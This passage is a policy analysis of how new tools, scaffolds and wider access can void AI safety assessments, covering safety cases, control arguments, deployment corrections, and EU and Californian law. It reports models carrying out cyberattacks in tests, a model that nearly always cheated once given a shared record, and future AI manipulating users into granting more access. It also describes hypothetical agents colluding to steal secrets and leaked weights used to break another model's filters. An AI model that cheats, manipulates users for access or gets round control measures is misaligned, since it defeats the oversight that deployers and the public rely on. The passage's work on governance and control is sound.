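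Regular reports can catch mistakes that no trigger would have caught. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during tests. The same report revealed that filters against bioweapons had been off for 11 months on a route that contractors used. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company downgraded its own February verdict. The earlier assessment failed because one route lacked a safeguard, and a wider margin on the model's test scores would not have helped.

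A trigger also needs a consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy commits the company to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development.

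### Low grades for company promises

In December 2025, the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each company out of 100% using 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

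Safety margins are graded under risk analysis and evaluation. The median score there was 17%, and a company that combined the best practices of all the companies would have scored only 39%, the lowest combined score of the four parts. Companies can't fix this part simply by copying each other, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to estimate a number like g. In governance, by contrast, the median was 20% and the combined score was 75%, so most companies had not adopted practices that a competitor already used.

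Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often leave themselves free to decide later, with phrases such as "as appropriate". In its framework, Google still says that it "may" run its early warning tests more often if progress suggests that its buffer is too small. This flexibility is sensible when nobody can predict the next scaffold, but outsiders can't tell whether Google has kept such a promise.

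The scores measure written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does, and the graders had to use their own judgement. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% applies to an earlier version.

### What a safety case depends on

A developer could instead approve a model under stated conditions and treat the approval as void when those conditions change. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that British regulators use in several industries. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if deployed in a particular setting for a particular period. The developer might have to show, for instance, that the probability of a catastrophe is below 0.1%. It would need a new assessment to extend the period.

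Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a safety case can use and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. A new tool affects each kind differently.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What a new tool can do to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant who can't walk | Reveal that the argument was wrong |
| Control | The robber is in jail | Make it false, by opening a way around the restrictions |
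| Trustworthiness | The robber is committed to obeying the law | Put that commitment in a situation nobody has tested |
| Deference | A trusted security manager says the diamond is safe | Make the manager's advice out of date |

To make an inability argument, a developer has to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. If that is true, it remains true when a customer connects a new tool. Testers who gave a model one code tool and a simple scaffold have shown much less. If they treat their result as an inability argument, a customer with a better scaffold may prove them wrong.

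To make an inability argument, testers first list ways the model, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. They design safer *proxy tasks* that a model would need to master before it could do any of these things, such as setting up an account on a website for paid online work. Then they train the model on human demonstrations of those tasks and check that it still fails. Finally, they have to argue that their team is about as good as the model's users at finding dangerous strategies.

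The last step is the hardest, because a test team probably won't find the best scaffold for a given task. Clymer and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. The developer can show that the model is so far from dangerous that no likely scaffold would make it dangerous, which again requires estimating g. Or it can follow progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, which works only if nobody else has the weights.

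Inability arguments will also stop working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a model able to automate half of all intellectual work would have some of the dangerous capabilities on the testers' list. Developers would then have to rely more on control arguments, which depend directly on what the model can access, so a change in access would be more likely to void the model's approval.

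Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already combines these arguments. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other sources. It considers such harm less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. If that is right, the access that matters most at present is the access a developer grants to its own models. This may change as agents like Dots and Muse spread.

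Some conditions in a safety case concern other people's behaviour. Clymer and colleagues give the example that companies allowed to fine-tune a model will follow the terms of service. As with the thousand deployers in the earlier example, each of a thousand customers may be very likely to comply even though at least one probably won't. Somebody also has to notice when a condition fails. Clymer and colleagues want outside auditors to keep checking after release and to revoke an approval as soon as new evidence invalidates it. They also want a separate team of experts to argue the case against the system.

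### Holding access still

If a change of access can void a test, the simplest remedy is to change access as little as possible. Stix and colleagues base their *Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025) on this idea. They think researchers understand too little about which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, so they focus on the deployment context, affordances and permissions, which people can set from outside.

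Reviewers would first ask where a system will work and what it will do there. Critical infrastructure, the military and AI research count as high-stakes contexts, and reviewers should also check whether one failure could spread to connected systems. For each affordance, they ask whether the task needs it, consider every action it makes possible, and use permissions to block the dangerous ones. Permissions should allow only what the task requires. Before reducing human oversight, a deployer should weigh the benefits against the risks.

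This would catch many careless grants. A company that wants summaries of its sales figures would give the agent permission to read one database, and a customer can follow the playbook without knowing how the model's weights work. The method is weaker for general-purpose agents. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, which makes about 8 million possible pairs, and a dangerous action may require two apps together. For example, one app might hold a company's passwords while another can send messages to strangers. A reviewer can't work through every action these apps make possible, and permission to run code allows an open-ended range of actions even by itself.

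Stix and colleagues add that future AI systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. This is a milder form of Yudkowsky's case (d), since the AI would only have to persuade one person to click a button. A deployer can reduce the danger by not letting the person who talks to the agent set its permissions.

Commercial pressure may be harder to resist than manipulation. Larger tasks require more access, and people buy agents in order to give them larger tasks. An agent that manages a company's purchasing needs a budget, and a rule that limits agents to the access their tasks require would allow it. A deployer can therefore follow that rule at every step and still end up with a very powerful system, unless somebody also decides that AI shouldn't do certain tasks.

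### Taking access back

Some dangers will appear only after release, whatever the testers do. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer could respond. Its first scenario involves no new tool and no retraining.

Suppose a company has long sold access to a model safely, and raises the hourly request limit because customers want more. People had already built software that runs the model as an agent, but these agents used up the old limit within minutes. The new limit lets them work, and new companies sell them widely to ordinary customers. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Other agents are working together to steal trade secrets about computer chips, and nobody knows who is directing them.

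The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then spends several months identifying those responsible and adding further safeguards before it lifts the limit again. The scenario is invented, but each step is plausible. The scaffold existed before the danger arose. The company probably regarded the limit as a matter of price and server capacity, but it had also been working as a safety measure. The long period of safe use was therefore evidence only about the model under that limit.

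O'Brien and colleagues list many corrections short of switching a model off. A developer can block certain users, cap requests, shorten the model's memory, filter its outputs, restrict its tools or autonomy, or forbid high-stakes uses. They want companies to decide in advance what will trigger each correction and who has the authority to order it. Contracts should state that these corrections may happen, and customers who provide essential services should have a simpler system or human staff to fall back on.

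Withdrawing a model becomes harder the longer it has been in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. A company that withdraws a model after two years may break its customers' products and lose those customers to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as dependence on them grows, which is also when a dangerous model could do the most damage.

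Corrections come after some harm, or at least after a warning. That works for the failures companies have had so far, which did limited damage. If a serious failure would be unrecoverable, the correction would have to come before the first one.

### What the law counts as a change

European and Californian law both build on company frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal use. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

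Who has these duties depends largely on training compute. The EU Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, compute also determines when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. As a rule, the modification must take more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Connecting a tool or writing a scaffold takes none, and even the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey that involved training would fall far short of a third. A customer can therefore greatly increase what a model can do without becoming its provider.

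The original developer may still have to update its report on the model. The Code of Practice requires an update if the developer has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because of a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. New tools can count as such a change even if the weights stay the same, but the developer has to find out about them and judge the change to be material.

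The customer who adds the tools generally has no such duty for the model. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which can cover a company that turns a general chatbot into software for screening job applicants. But those rules depend on what the system is used for, and a customer could give an agent a large budget and run hundreds of copies of it for a purpose the rules don't cover.

SB 53 leaves more to the developer, who must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The developer's framework must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial, so whether added tools count depends largely on the developer's own definition. A customer who only adds tools has no duty under these provisions, because they apply to companies that train models. California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents,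 which include loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note, but these reports come after the event.

A company's voluntary promises may differ from the ones a court would enforce. Anthropic says that where SB 53's requirements differ from its policy, it addresses them in separate documents. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the same purpose in May 2026. A regulator who wants to know whether a new tool requires a new test would have to check these documents.

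Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which developers should have duties, because training compute is easy to count and roughly indicates a model's capability. But they can't show when an assessment has expired. To do that, a law would need triggers based on access, such as the first time a model can spend money without approval, or a tenfold increase in the number of copies one customer runs.

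### A wait before AI helps build AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to pace development. The speed limit would restrict a model's use rather than its release, making a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in its own AI research.

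The period starts when training ends, so it covers the internal use that a pre-release test can miss. It also keeps the model from one especially dangerous kind of work while people study it, which writes a stepwise grant of access into law. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter period, which covers the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Häggström (2026) quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

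Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the proposal's effect. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because research continued during each wait with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly worse than the new one being held back. The figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but this explanation for the small effect is convincing.

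It also points to a gap in the 60-day wait, which begins when a company trains a new model but not when it gives an old one a better scaffold or runs a thousand more copies of it. During the 60 days, engineers could keep improving the software around the previous model. The evaluators inside companies might be more useful here, because they could see what employees see and notice a change of access on the day it happens.

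### Who would do all the testing

Suppose a thorough evaluation takes a team one week, and a thousand deployers each change their setup once a month. Testing every change would take 12,000 team-weeks a year, or about 230 teams working full time. Few organisations can do such tests, and most of the changes would be harmless.

A developer could instead test a few levels of access and let deployers adjust access freely within each one. At the lowest level, agents might only read files. At the next, they might spend up to $50 a day and run as ten copies. Only a deployer going beyond the highest tested level would need a new evaluation. This takes much less testing, and it works fairly well for capability, since a model that can't break into a network with many tools probably can't do it with fewer. It works less well for behaviour. In Vaid's experiments, a shared record of teammates' work turned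 a fairly honest model into one that nearly always cheated, and access to that record wouldn't have counted as a higher level under any sensible scheme.

The developer would also have to enforce the levels. If it hosts the model, it can cap the number of requests, refuse certain customers and control the tools it supplies itself. But it knows much less about what a customer's own software does, and it may be unable to tell a reply that moves money from one in a training exercise. Contracts and audits could cover some of this, though large companies could afford them more easily than small ones.

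None of this works for released weights, because the developer can't take them back. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A control argument also fails, since anyone with the weights can remove the controls. The developer would need an inability argument that holds under any scaffold or fine-tuning for as long as copies exist, with a safety margin large enough to cover those changes.

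Released weights can also undo the approval of another model that its developer still controls. In O'Brien and colleagues' second scenario, one company's weights leak, and people use the leaked model to invent attacks on the filters around another company's more capable model. Those filters had worked for six months. The second company can't repair them fast enough, so it withdraws its model from every customer, although it had changed neither the model nor the access it allowed.
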